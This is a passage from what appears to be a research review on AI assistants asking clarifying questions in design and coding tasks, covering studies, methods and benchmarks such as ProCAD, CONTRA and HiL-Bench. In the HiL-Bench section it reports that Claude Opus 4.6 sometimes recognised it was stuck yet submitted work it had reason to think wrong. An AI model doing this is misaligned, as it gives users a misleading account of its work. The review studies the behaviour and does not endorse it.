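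Experts who couldn't hear the designer sometimes misread what they saw. One mistook a glue stick for a bolt. The same expert saw the cursor stop and wondered whether the designer had noticed a mistake, when the designer was measuring a physical bolt. Another expert criticised a drone's structure as too weak, although the designer had said aloud that some of its parts were placeholders.

The clearest example is a hook that one designer drew three times. The expert with the silent recording could only guess that the designer hadn't liked the first two versions. The designer's comments gave the reasons, which the finished model doesn't contain. One change made the hook stronger, another kept a slope below 45 degrees so that a 3D printer could make it, and a third was needed because the hook got in the way when the parts slid together.

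Speech mattered most for advice about the product itself, such as its purpose, shape and manufacture. Among designers working from scratch, 62% of such comments were helpful when the expert had heard the designer, compared with 28% when the expert hadn't. For instance, an expert with a silent recording warned one designer that a part was impossible to manufacture because the expert assumed a machine would cut it from solid material, when the designer was going to 3D print it. The percentages come from only five designers, and each designer's two reviews came from different experts, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Advice about commands and modelling methods was useful with or without sound.

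The designers also preferred comments that told them what to do. They rated as helpful 86% of the recommendations that came with a reason, but only 32% of the explanations that didn't recommend anything.

Designers still left out important information when thinking aloud. About 36% of their remarks described what they were doing in the software, much of which a command log would also show, and 29% gave reasons. After hearing the experts' comments, one designer realised they had never mentioned how they planned to make the part or why they had allowed such a large tolerance. Another said explaining everything clearly would turn the session into a lecture and leave time for perhaps 5% of the work.

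Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI assistant ask a few specific questions instead of relying on constant narration. At the start of a session, it could ask what the product is for and how it will be made, then ask more when the designer begins a new component or changes tasks. The designers said they would welcome help when they were stuck, opened an unfamiliar model or didn't know what to do next. The assistant could offer help after remarks such as "I don't know" or "Is this fine?" An idle cursor is a worse signal, because an assistant that relied on it would have interrupted the designer who was measuring a bolt.

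These ideas about timing are untested, because the designers heard the comments days after they finished. Speech also can't reveal a need the designer hasn't thought of, such as room for the socket wrench.

### Questions for clients before the first meeting

Engineers and designers often have to learn what a client wants when the client knows much less about design than they do. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 11 people at ten small design companies, including the architect quoted in the title. A graphic designer described clients who offer complete creative freedom but turn out not to mean it. The designers wanted a tool that would prepare clients for the first meeting without replacing that meeting.

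The researchers built four versions of a questionnaire with 17 questions about an organisation and its visual identity, such as its logo and colours. The questions came either in an ordinary online form or from a chatbot that used the language model GPT-4o mini. In each format, one version had clients write all their answers, and the other let them choose from options for many questions, including pairs of adjectives, images and colours. The chatbot based its options on the client's earlier answers. Fifty people each tried one version while imagining that they were about to meet a designer.

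The chatbot made answers clearer. One researcher, who didn't know which version each answer came from, rated clarity from 0 (illegible text) to 2 (complete sentences without significant grammatical problems). When clients had options to choose from, answers given to the chatbot scored 0.50 higher than answers given on the form. But a language model wrote the options, so clients who clicked one submitted a well-formed answer, and some of that gain may reflect the model's grammar rather than the client's thinking. When clients wrote their own answers, the chatbot's advantage was 0.21. The study found no comparable improvement in specificity or relevance, which would matter more to a designer.

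People liked all four versions, but they found the chatbot less efficient and less dependable than the form. Dependability measures whether users feel in control and find a system predictable. On a scale from −3 to +3, the chatbot lowered dependability by 0.64 and the options by 0.50. Users complained that the chatbot was slow, repeated itself and didn't let them go back to change an answer. Some also found none of the options fitted.

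The chatbot's follow-up questions were crude. It asked clients to elaborate on any answer shorter than 60 characters, usually without referring to anything specific. It also asked about things they had already mentioned, because the researchers had made it cover every topic on the list. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this chatbot than against conversation in general. Still, Paludan and colleagues recommend putting an AI assistant inside a form, where people can see and revise all their answers.

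At the end, every client saw their answers in four forms: word for word, as a summary, as an AI-written interpretation, and as a list of questions to think about before the meeting. Many liked the interpretation because it put their ideas in new words and helped them notice what they had meant. But one said parts of it were made up, and several wanted to edit it.

When the researchers showed the tool to seven of the companies, one designer wanted to read the client's own words first, to avoid being influenced by the AI interpretation. Another would trust the interpretation if the client had approved it, though approval means less if the client has no firm opinion. Some designers wanted the tool to ask about needs rather than solutions. A client who has picked a colour from a list may become attached to it before the designer has suggested anything better.

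Clients felt about equally prepared with all four versions. Every version asked the same questions, so the experiment can't show how much the questions helped. The projects were imaginary and the clients never met a designer, so it also can't show whether the tool would have saved any of the architect's 100 hours.

### Critique from several professional viewpoints

A brief may also leave out what other people on the project need. In interviews for *CritiqueCrew* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a front-end engineer recalled a designer who wanted an unusual font that would have made the software harder to maintain. A designer recalled a product manager who insisted on putting a feature at the top of the screen, against the company's design rules. Such conflicts often come up in meetings after the designer has finished a draft.

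CritiqueCrew is a tool that works inside Figma, a program for designing the screens of apps and websites. It uses a language model to review a design from three viewpoints: user experience, product goals and engineering. A coordinator then groups the comments, puts the most serious first, and points out where they conflict. For example, the product review may recommend a button in the brand colour, while the user-experience review notes that people with poor eyesight couldn't read it. The tool presents this as a tradeoff and leaves the decision to the designer, who can ask for the reasons behind each review and preview changes on the screen.

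Chen and colleagues tested the tool in two experiments, each with 24 professional designers. Every designer spent 20 minutes on each of two designs, using a different tool for each. The researchers had planted about 16 problems in each design. Three experts who didn't know which tool a designer had used rated the results from 1 to 7.

The first experiment compared CritiqueCrew with SpecAI, an existing Figma plugin that gives designers a list of problems. The second compared CritiqueCrew with a version of itself that had the same interface but only one reviewer, whose instructions combined all three viewpoints.

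| | SpecAI | CritiqueCrew, first experiment | Single reviewer | CritiqueCrew, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| Expert rating (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 52.0 | 40.6 | 59.9 | 54.9 |
| Trust in the tool (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 3.76 | 2.71 | 2.93 |

The second experiment is more informative because the two versions looked the same to users. With separate reviewers, designers solved about one more problem and produced somewhat better designs than with a single reviewer. However, the single-reviewer version also lacked a separate coordinator, so the improvement may have come from better-organised comments. The researchers also chose the planted problems to match the three reviewers' viewpoints, so separate reviewers would probably have less of an advantage on problems that weren't chosen to fit them, such as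 a legal requirement.

The workload and trust scores depend heavily on the setting. CritiqueCrew scored 3.76 for trust in the first experiment and 2.93 in the second, which involved different designers and designs. That difference is almost four times as large as the difference between the two versions in the second experiment. Higher trust also helps only if the advice is right.

When the reviewers disagreed, some designers looked for a compromise, while others rejected the advice but got a new idea from the disagreement. In the second experiment, about half of the questions designers put to a particular reviewer went to the user-experience reviewer, and only 17% went to the engineer. One designer said they didn't care what the engineer thought at that stage and just wanted to finish. An agent could therefore ask which viewpoints matter now and save the others for a later review, unless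 another reviewer has found something that would be hard to change later.

A language model simulated the three reviewers, generating objections that a product manager or an engineer might raise. No real product managers or engineers took part in the two experiments.

### How a question affects the person who answers it

The question about servicing improved a bracket because it prompted the designer to think about something new, even though the operator already knew that the brief left out bolt clearances. The value-of-information calculation assigns no value to a question if the agent already knows the answer. Tests with simulated users can easily miss this effect on the designer.

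The calculation also assumes that a question can do no harm beyond the burden of asking it, as long as the agent interprets the answer correctly. The case of the designer who spoiled a correct load setup is a counterexample, because the question led the designer to change the design before the assistant could use any answer.

An agent could include both effects in its estimate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a load setup is wrong. A vague question about errors leads half of the engineers with a wrong setup to fix it, but 10% of those with a correct setup to spoil it. Engineers then fix the setup in 10% of cases and spoil it in 8%, so the question hardly helps. If the chance of an error is only 10%, they fix it in 5% of cases and spoil it in 9%, and the agent would do better not to ask.

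The agent can improve those odds by checking the setup first and then asking about something the engineer can verify. The engineer can check the answer to "Which side holds the engine's weight?" against the drawing, whereas "What would happen if the loads were wrong?" mostly suggests that they are. The agent should also say whether it is asking because it found a mismatch, in which case it should show the evidence, or only because it is running through a checklist.

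The agent should also be careful about treating an answer as design intent. The designer who defended the fixed surface was sincere but mistaken, and an agent that accepted the explanation would have recorded a misunderstanding as intent. A stress simulation could have shown that the force had no effect. Some answers can't be tested this way. For example, a client may say they want a serious-looking logo because "serious" was one of the options they were given. The agent could ask for an example in the client's own words before treating "serious" as a requirement.

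## Experiments on methods for asking better questions

In the bracket study, the person who typed the assistant's questions already knew what the brief left out, but an AI system has to find the gaps itself. Researchers have trained models on requests with known gaps, compared programs that follow different readings of a request, and rewarded questions that help an agent finish its task.

Most of these experiments use a simulated user. The researchers take a complete request, remove or change part of it, and give the result to the system being tested. The simulated user uses the complete request to answer the system's questions.

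*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for simulating users: experiments with people are expensive and hard to reproduce. Researchers can also test every method with the same simulated user. Because they deliberately left gaps in the requests, they know which questions a good system should ask.

### Auditing a CAD request

*Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ProCAD, which turns a written description of a part into a program for CadQuery, a Python library for building CAD models. One language model, the clarifier, checks the description for missing or conflicting dimensions. If it finds none, it passes the description on unchanged. Otherwise it asks all its questions in one message and rewrites the description to include the answers. A second model then writes the program.

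In one test, the description of a mounting plate gave the holes a radius of 8 in one place and 10 in another. ProCAD's clarifier asked which was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same role, identified the conflict too, but also asked whether the hole positions were correct, although the description stated them clearly.

Yuan and colleagues define the clarifier's goal as a reward:

R = −CD(y) − λ × C(h)

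CD(y) is the geometric error of the part that program y produces, measured by Chamfer distance, which is based on how far points on each shape's surface are from the nearest points on the other. C(h) is the burden of the conversation h, such as the number of rounds or words, and λ sets how heavily that burden counts.

The researchers trained the clarifier to imitate examples of asking everything at once, rather than training it on this reward directly. They chose this behaviour because they assumed that users answer every clear question correctly, in which case extra rounds only add to the burden.

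The examples began with parts that had known CadQuery programs. GPT-5-mini described each part in words, and a description was kept if the same model could rebuild the part from it. Descriptions that repeatedly failed went to CAD experts. GPT-5-mini then damaged some descriptions by leaving out dimensions or making them conflict. A damaged description went into the data only if it raised the geometric error at least tenfold, which excluded gaps that the coding model could fill by guessing. The clarifier trained on 6,063 examples, just over half of which were complete descriptions that called for no question.

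ProCAD's clarifier gave a mean error (times 1,000) of 0.63 on 2,469 test descriptions, compared with 2.69 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the clarifier for the same coding model. The median was 0.08 with either one, so the choice made little difference for a typical part. The gap in the mean comes from a minority of badly wrong parts. For example, when a description of a cylindrical rod omitted the radius, Claude asked nothing and the coding model had to guess it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so current models may do better without special training.

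Yuan and colleagues also scored how well-aimed the questions were. A language model acting as judge matched each question to the planted gaps. Precision is the share of questions that matched a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the clarifier asked about. The score, known as F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the mounting plate, Claude asked two questions and one matched the only gap in the description, so its precision was 0.5, its recall was 1 and its F1 was 0.67. ProCAD asked a single question and scored 1. A clarifier also scores 1 if it asks nothing about a complete description. On average, ProCAD scored 0.97 and Claude scored 0.85.

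Nearly all of ProCAD's remaining failures came from asking too little. It succeeded on 98% of descriptions with one problem but only 77% of those with two.

A separate test on descriptions with several problems supports asking everything at once. With Claude as the clarifier, the mean error was 1.87 when it asked all its questions in one message and 1.96 when it asked one per round. Limiting it to a single question raised the error to 4.07, while forcing it to ask a follow-up left the error at 1.85 but nearly tripled the time. These results probably depend on the kind of information that is missing. Knowing the radius of a hole doesn't help determine the thickness of the plate, so both questions can be asked together. A single message would probably work less well when one answer raises the next question, as when an engineer decides to print a part instead of machining it.

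The scoring also counts a description as complete once it specifies the shape. If a fully dimensioned bracket left no room for a socket wrench, a clarifier that asked about the wrench would score 0.

### Comparing programs that follow different readings

A language model that writes a program has to choose one interpretation of the request, even if its output doesn't mention the others. Mu and colleagues' ClarifyGPT therefore has the model write several programs for the same request and runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, it treats the request as ambiguous. Given "sort a list", some programs might put the smallest number first and others the largest. ClarifyGPT then shows the model one program for each distinct set of outputs and has it write questions about the differences.

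Ten people answered ClarifyGPT's questions on 140 short programming problems that it had flagged as ambiguous. Across the full set of 427 problems, GPT-4's success rate rose from 71% to 81% with their answers and to 79% with simulated ones. These similar results are weaker evidence for the simulated user than they appear, because both the people and the simulator could see test cases with the expected results. They worked out their answers from those tests instead of saying what they wanted, and the answers may have included details that helped the program pass the tests.

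ClarifyGPT also asks many needless questions, because programs can disagree when one of them has a bug. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by reversing the order. It first has a language model list possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and then tests whether the answer matters.

CONTRA first drops questions that don't concern what the program must do and questions that the request already answers. For the latter, the model has to cite the text that answers the question. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. CONTRA runs all six on at least seven inputs. It accepts an output only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it, so one buggy program can't create a false difference. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least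 one input. This is a rough check that the answer would change what the agent does, which in theory it must for the question to have any value.

CONTRA then asks the remaining questions one at a time. After each answer, the model drops any question that the answer has settled. It stops when no more questions seem necessary, or after five.

Several of the same researchers had already built a benchmark for this kind of method, *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 419 programming problems, each with one to three pieces of information deleted. If the model asks about a deleted piece, a simulated user supplies it. Otherwise the simulated user replies that the point isn't ambiguous.

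Most of the models tested asked too few questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about 0.3 questions per problem, when the problems needed 1.6 on average. When two pieces of information were missing, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. The benchmark's own score for questions gives more credit to early ones, but a model can still get full marks if it asks one of three needed questions and then stops. F1 is more informative because it counts the needed questions the model never asked.

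These are the results for CONTRA and three alternatives, averaged over four models that included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume, in which a second agent reviews that decision | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

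CONTRA did clearly better, but it still missed most of the deleted information, and more than half of its questions were unnecessary by the benchmark's standard. Its filter also discarded some good questions. With GPT-5-mini, removing the six-program check lowered precision from 36% to 28% but raised recall from 35% to 39%.

The better questions barely improved the finished programs. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the incomplete problems with CONTRA, 64.0% with ClarifyGPT, and 62.5% when it decided for itself whether to ask. A strong model can probably guess many of the missing details. It may also have seen the original problems in training, since they are public. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their benchmark. A model can't have memorised a private design brief, so good questions might help more there.

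Running six programs for every candidate question also takes a lot of computation. A version of CONTRA that checks a question only just before asking it cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1 changed by less than two percentage points for three of the models but fell from 50% to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A design agent could use the same idea by running the solver once for each possible answer and asking only if the resulting brackets differ in some way that matters. In the bracket study, a solver run took half an hour, so the agent would need a faster approximation or a short list of questions.

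### Rewarding questions that matter

CONTRA checks whether an answer would change the program, but not how much the change matters or whether the user knows the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both of these questions for software tasks. They had GPT-5 write versions of 500 real bug reports and change requests that left out certain kinds of information, such as the error message or the software version. A coding agent tried to solve the tasks without asking anything. It solved 24% of 700 incomplete versions, compared with 44% when the reports were complete.

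To find out which omissions hurt most, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of information present, then calculated a Shapley value for each kind. The error message's Shapley value, for example, is how much adding the message changes the prediction, averaged over every order of adding the different kinds.

Information about the error had about a third of the total weight, followed by details of how to implement the fix (18%), the software version and environment (16%), steps to reproduce the problem (14%) and the expected behaviour (about 10%). This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap, but error messages plausibly help because they often show where the code failed.

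Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the most damaging gaps aren't the most common ones, but their figures are inconsistent. In their table of 112 badly incomplete reports, error information is missing from 65% and expected behaviour from 33%, while their discussion swaps the two numbers. If the table is right, missing error information is both the most common gap and the most damaging.

They also looked at which questions users can answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete bug report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something small and specific that the user could see or do. For example, users can respond to "Share the stack trace" by copying text from the screen, but "What is the middleware execution order?" concerns the program's internals, which someone reporting a bug seldom knows.

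Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a fairly small language model that only asks questions. Its reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer
- the share that aren't generic or repetitive
- the share that the user can answer
- the average importance of what the questions ask about, based on the Shapley values

A set of questions that fails one check gets no reward. Otherwise the model could do well on the third score by asking about facts already in the report.

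One test report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI generated requests for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's own spacing, which few users would know.

The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 incomplete reports when no questions were asked, 35.6% after GPT-5 asked questions and 36.8% after CLARITI did. With complete reports, it solved 41.6%. The agent solved only three more reports with CLARITI than with GPT-5, but CLARITI asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 per report compared with 5.1. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable.

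When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. Questions from GPT-5 nano were also 34% answerable, yet they raised success to 29.6%, so something else about the researchers' questions probably got worse too.

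Training can also help very small models. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 10,000 vague coding requests paired with suitable questions. Student programmers preferred its questions to the untrained model's for precision and focus in 68% of cases. However, the students hadn't written the requests, so they could only judge whether a question sounded useful. Researchers have also trained an agent on its score in HiL-Bench, a benchmark of asking for help.

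### Confirming what the user meant

An agent can ask a good question, receive a correct answer and still get the design wrong. ProCAD's clarifier occasionally put a correct answer in the wrong place, for example by swapping the values for two axes. The user can catch such a mistake only if the agent shows how it understood the answer.

A restated specification does this for the whole request. ProCAD produces one, but in the experiments the specification went straight to the coding model, so the results don't show whether a person would notice two swapped coordinates in a paragraph of dimensions. An engineer would probably spot them sooner in a picture of the part.

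A test case confirms one behaviour at a time. TiCoder, a 2024 system that Fang and colleagues mention as earlier work, generates tests, collects the user's feedback on them, and uses it to rank candidate programs. One problem in ClarifyCodeBench calls for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. A system could ask whether A = 2 and B = 3 should give 25, which a user who can't read code could answer.

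The test has to use an input on which the two readings differ. With the inputs 2 and 3, one reading gives 25 and the other gives 7, so the agent can show both results and let the user choose. If the request is to sort a list, testing with the list 5, 5 is useless because ascending and descending order give the same result.

Fang and colleagues built an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that looks for such inputs after the agent has finished. A second model reviews the request and the new code for decisions the request left open. For each such decision, it can write an alternative version of the code and a test that the current version passes and the alternative fails. In a demonstration, the agent had to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. Its code also advertised other formats that it found available. The add-on flagged this choice and linked it to a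 test that showed the difference.

On 40 tasks from real Python projects, the add-on listed 262 decisions, and 44% of them were missing from the agent's own account of its work. A language model judged the quality of the reports, so the test doesn't show whether developers would read them or make better decisions as a result. In the demonstration, the report appeared about 130 seconds after the request, although the coding took only 40 seconds.

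For the bracket, the agent could show two versions of the design, one where a socket wrench fits on the bolts and one where it hits metal. An engineer could then choose between them without having thought about clearance beforehand.

### What simulated users hide

Simulated users seldom give wrong answers. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, reviewed 312 simulated replies and found only four errors. But a simulated user can answer correctly and still behave very differently from a real person.

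*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones. The simulated customers volunteered more details and were more polite. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the people's. An agent that is given all the details at the start has less need to ask questions, so testing it with such a simulated customer can hide its failure to ask.

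Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the language model that played the user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

Both studies used customer-service tasks, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. But simulated programmers seem to be too helpful as well. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares real coding sessions with simulated replays. One real user complained that the display was "just like not updating". In the replay, the simulated user identified a programming mistake and told the agent how to fix it. The simulator included code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users.

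Newer simulated users are less cooperative. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) models its user on developers who write short messages and add requirements as they go, and the user in *UserSWE* (2026) can describe a symptom vaguely or blame the wrong cause. It is hard to make a simulator realistic through instructions alone. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

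Yuan and colleagues also tested their CAD clarifier with people. Participants rewrote the complete descriptions of 100 sampled parts to make them ambiguous, then answered the clarifier's questions. CAD experts scored the conversations.

| Clarifier | Question score (F1), simulated user | Question score, people | Mean error × 1,000, simulated user | Mean error × 1,000, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
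| ProCAD | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 2.69 | 9.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.25 | 9.38 | 13.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, the model ProCAD started from | 0.67 | 0.02 | 11.68 | 13.98 |

ProCAD stayed ahead in the test with people, but every clarifier scored lower than in the simulated test. Part of the drop comes from a change in the test items. In the simulated test, 1,000 of the 2,469 descriptions were complete, and a clarifier scored 1 on each of these by asking nothing. A clarifier that never asked questions would have averaged 0.41 in the simulated test and 0 in the test with people. On the damaged descriptions in the simulated test, ProCAD must have averaged at least 0.94 and Claude at least 0.75. The change in test items therefore explains little of ProCAD's drop and at most about two-fifths of Claude's.

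The judges also changed, from a language model to experts. That probably matters less, because human and language-model judgments agreed on more than 96% of 100 simulated examples. Much of the remaining fall probably comes from people leaving things out differently from GPT-5-mini, which damaged the descriptions for both ProCAD's training and the simulated test. ProCAD had therefore trained on the same kinds of gaps as those in the simulated test.

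The people in this test could see the complete description, just as those who answered ClarifyGPT's questions could see the test cases. But if an agent asks an engineer how much extra weight they would accept to make a bracket repairable, the engineer has nowhere to look up the answer.

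## Benchmarks of whether agents ask when they should

Researchers who develop a questioning method usually design its test too. A benchmark gives many agents the same incomplete tasks, so it can show whether failing to ask is a general weakness and whether newer models still have it.

Benchmark makers take a task that agents can already solve, then delete, blur or contradict some of its information and give the agent a way to ask questions, usually through a simulated user. They score the questions separately from the finished work because an agent can ask perfect questions and still build the wrong thing. It can also get full marks for the work by correctly guessing a missing requirement, although it may guess wrong next time.

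How a benchmark makes its tasks ambiguous affects the scores. *ClarEval* rewrites short programming problems in three ways: it leaves out the goal, leaves out a technical condition, or replaces a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". GPT-4o solved 89% of the clear problems but only 9% of the ambiguous ones. It did worst on vague terms (7%, versus about 10% for each of the other types), perhaps because a vague request still looks complete. The difference between types is only five or six problems, but *ClarEval* reports that vague terms were also hardest for most of the other models.

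### Scoring the questions

The usual score is again F1, which is low if either precision (the share of questions that hit a planted gap) or recall (the share of gaps they hit) is low. Suppose a task has four gaps:

| Agent | Questions | Gaps found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Asks one good question | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Asks five, three of them good | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
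| Asks about everything | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

If each good question finds one gap, F1 equals 2 × gaps found / (questions asked + total gaps). One more wasted question therefore lowers the score by the same amount as one more missed gap.

That tradeoff suits design work poorly. In the bracket example, a question took half an hour and a wrong guess took 10 hours to fix. Suppose a task has four such gaps. An agent that asks 12 questions and finds all four gaps has an F1 of 0.50 and takes 6 hours of the engineer's time. An agent that asks two questions, each of which finds a gap, and guesses wrong on the other two has a higher F1 of 0.67 but takes 21 hours, including 20 to fix the wrong guesses.

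F1 also doesn't measure how an agent spreads its questions across turns, so ClarEval records the turn in which an agent obtains each missing condition. GPT5-Coder needed 1.5 turns on average because it tended to put its questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4 because it would ask about the data type, wait for the answer, and only then ask about the sort order.

A benchmark should also include complete tasks, where the agent should ask no questions. ClarifyCodeBench has 80 of these and 419 incomplete problems. In tests of the questioning method CONTRA, any question about a complete problem lowered a method's precision.

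### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) modified 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve. Half involve changing a large software project, and half involve writing a database query to answer a plain-language question. Trained annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42% are missing information, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. One task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but includes the names of schools in the south.

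Every gap had to be realistic, block a correct solution, and have one exact answer that the agent could neither guess nor look up. Each task went through five or six rounds of human review. Automatic checks then confirmed that agents with no way to ask succeeded at most 5% of the time, and that at least one model succeeded close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

The agent asks questions through a tool run by another language model. If a question is about a planted gap, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

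Most of the gaps appear only once the agent starts exploring its environment. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had to ask without seeing it.

Each cell below gives the result for database queries first and for software changes second. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with complete information | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall |
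|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 55% / 57% | 14% / 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 54% / 52% | 23% / 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 36% / 48% | 59% / 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 54% / 26% | 61% / 35% |

Trinh and colleagues report that, across both kinds of task, agents solved 75–89% when they had complete information but 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask.

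Part of that collapse occurs because an agent has to close every gap to solve a task. If it finds each of four gaps half the time, it finds all four in one attempt out of 16, and succeeds at least once in three attempts only 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the gaps overall and solved 24% of the tasks. A low pass rate therefore doesn't mean that an agent rarely asks, though the two GPT models did ask little and found only about a fifth of the gaps.

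The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models asked one or two questions per task and proceeded on wrong assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 had a document stating that a column didn't exist in the database, but wrote a query that used the column anyway. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to target the missing information.

Claude investigated for much longer than the others, using up to five times as many tokens. Sometimes it noted in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. The paper reports this in 45% of one class of failures, based on only 20 failures from runs where Claude had no way to ask. In 8 of 20 failures where it could ask, it still submitted work it had reason to think was wrong.

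Trinh and colleagues then tried to improve the judgment of Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Each question that addressed a gap added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. They trained separate versions for database queries and software, each on 120 tasks with 30 more held back for testing. Precision, recall and the number of solved tasks all rose. Training on database queries also improved the questions about software, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than a list of typical database problems.

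This reward penalizes extra questions much less than F1 does. In a task with four gaps, a hit adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting. Every training task contained gaps, so the model could not learn when not to ask.

### How newer models do

The models in that table date from early 2026, and scores have since risen a lot. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the ranking Scale Labs keeps up to date for its benchmark, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. GPT-5.3 Codex is last with 4%. These appear to be pass rates over three attempts. The runs differ from the paper's, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in the ranking and 24% in the paper.

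Better coding can explain only a small part of the rise. Newer models do code better, and Scale Labs lists several at about 99% on a fully specified software benchmark. But Claude Opus 4.6 already solved about 80% of HiL-Bench tasks when given complete information. If it had never failed for lack of skill, its 38% score would have risen to roughly 48%. By the earlier arithmetic, an agent that solves 80% of tasks within three attempts must find about 80% of the gaps.

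GPT-5.5 asked about more of the gaps than GPT-5.4 did (recall rose from 25% to 53%) without wasting a larger share of its questions (precision was 53% for both). It also solved 29% of tasks, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4.

Progress hasn't been steady, since GPT-5.5 scores 40% in the ranking and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32%. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and Trinh and colleagues showed that training on such tasks works, so some developers may have trained their models on this skill or even on these tasks. The gains may therefore be smaller on other kinds of gap.

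### Ask2Decide: facts that matter and facts that only seem to

HiL-Bench treats every planted gap in the agent's information as worth a question. Ask2Decide, the November 2026 benchmark from *From Questions to Decisions*, uses a solver to determine which gaps are worth asking about. Its 43 tasks are planning problems, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses to shifts. The agent gets a request and a set of records, and it can run its own solver. An operator, usually simulated, knows facts about the current day that are missing from the records.

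In one task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door. According to the records, vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 today, which doesn't affect the best plan. The researchers call the second fact a twin, and 95 of the 235 hidden facts are controls of this kind. An agent that asks about everything will learn as many twins as relevant facts, while an agent that works out what its plan depends on should learn more of the relevant ones.

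To label a fact, the solver looks for the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds:

regret = the minimum over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. For any other plan, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best. The regret is 0 if one plan is best either way.

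A fact can lower the profit an agent expects without changing its decision, in which case the fact has no regret. In a candy-blending task, the best blend earns $2,800. An agent that doesn't know the true price of glucose syrup expects to earn $3,250 but chooses the same blend, so asking about the price gains nothing. Knowing the price of maltose does change the blend, and its regret is 0.093.

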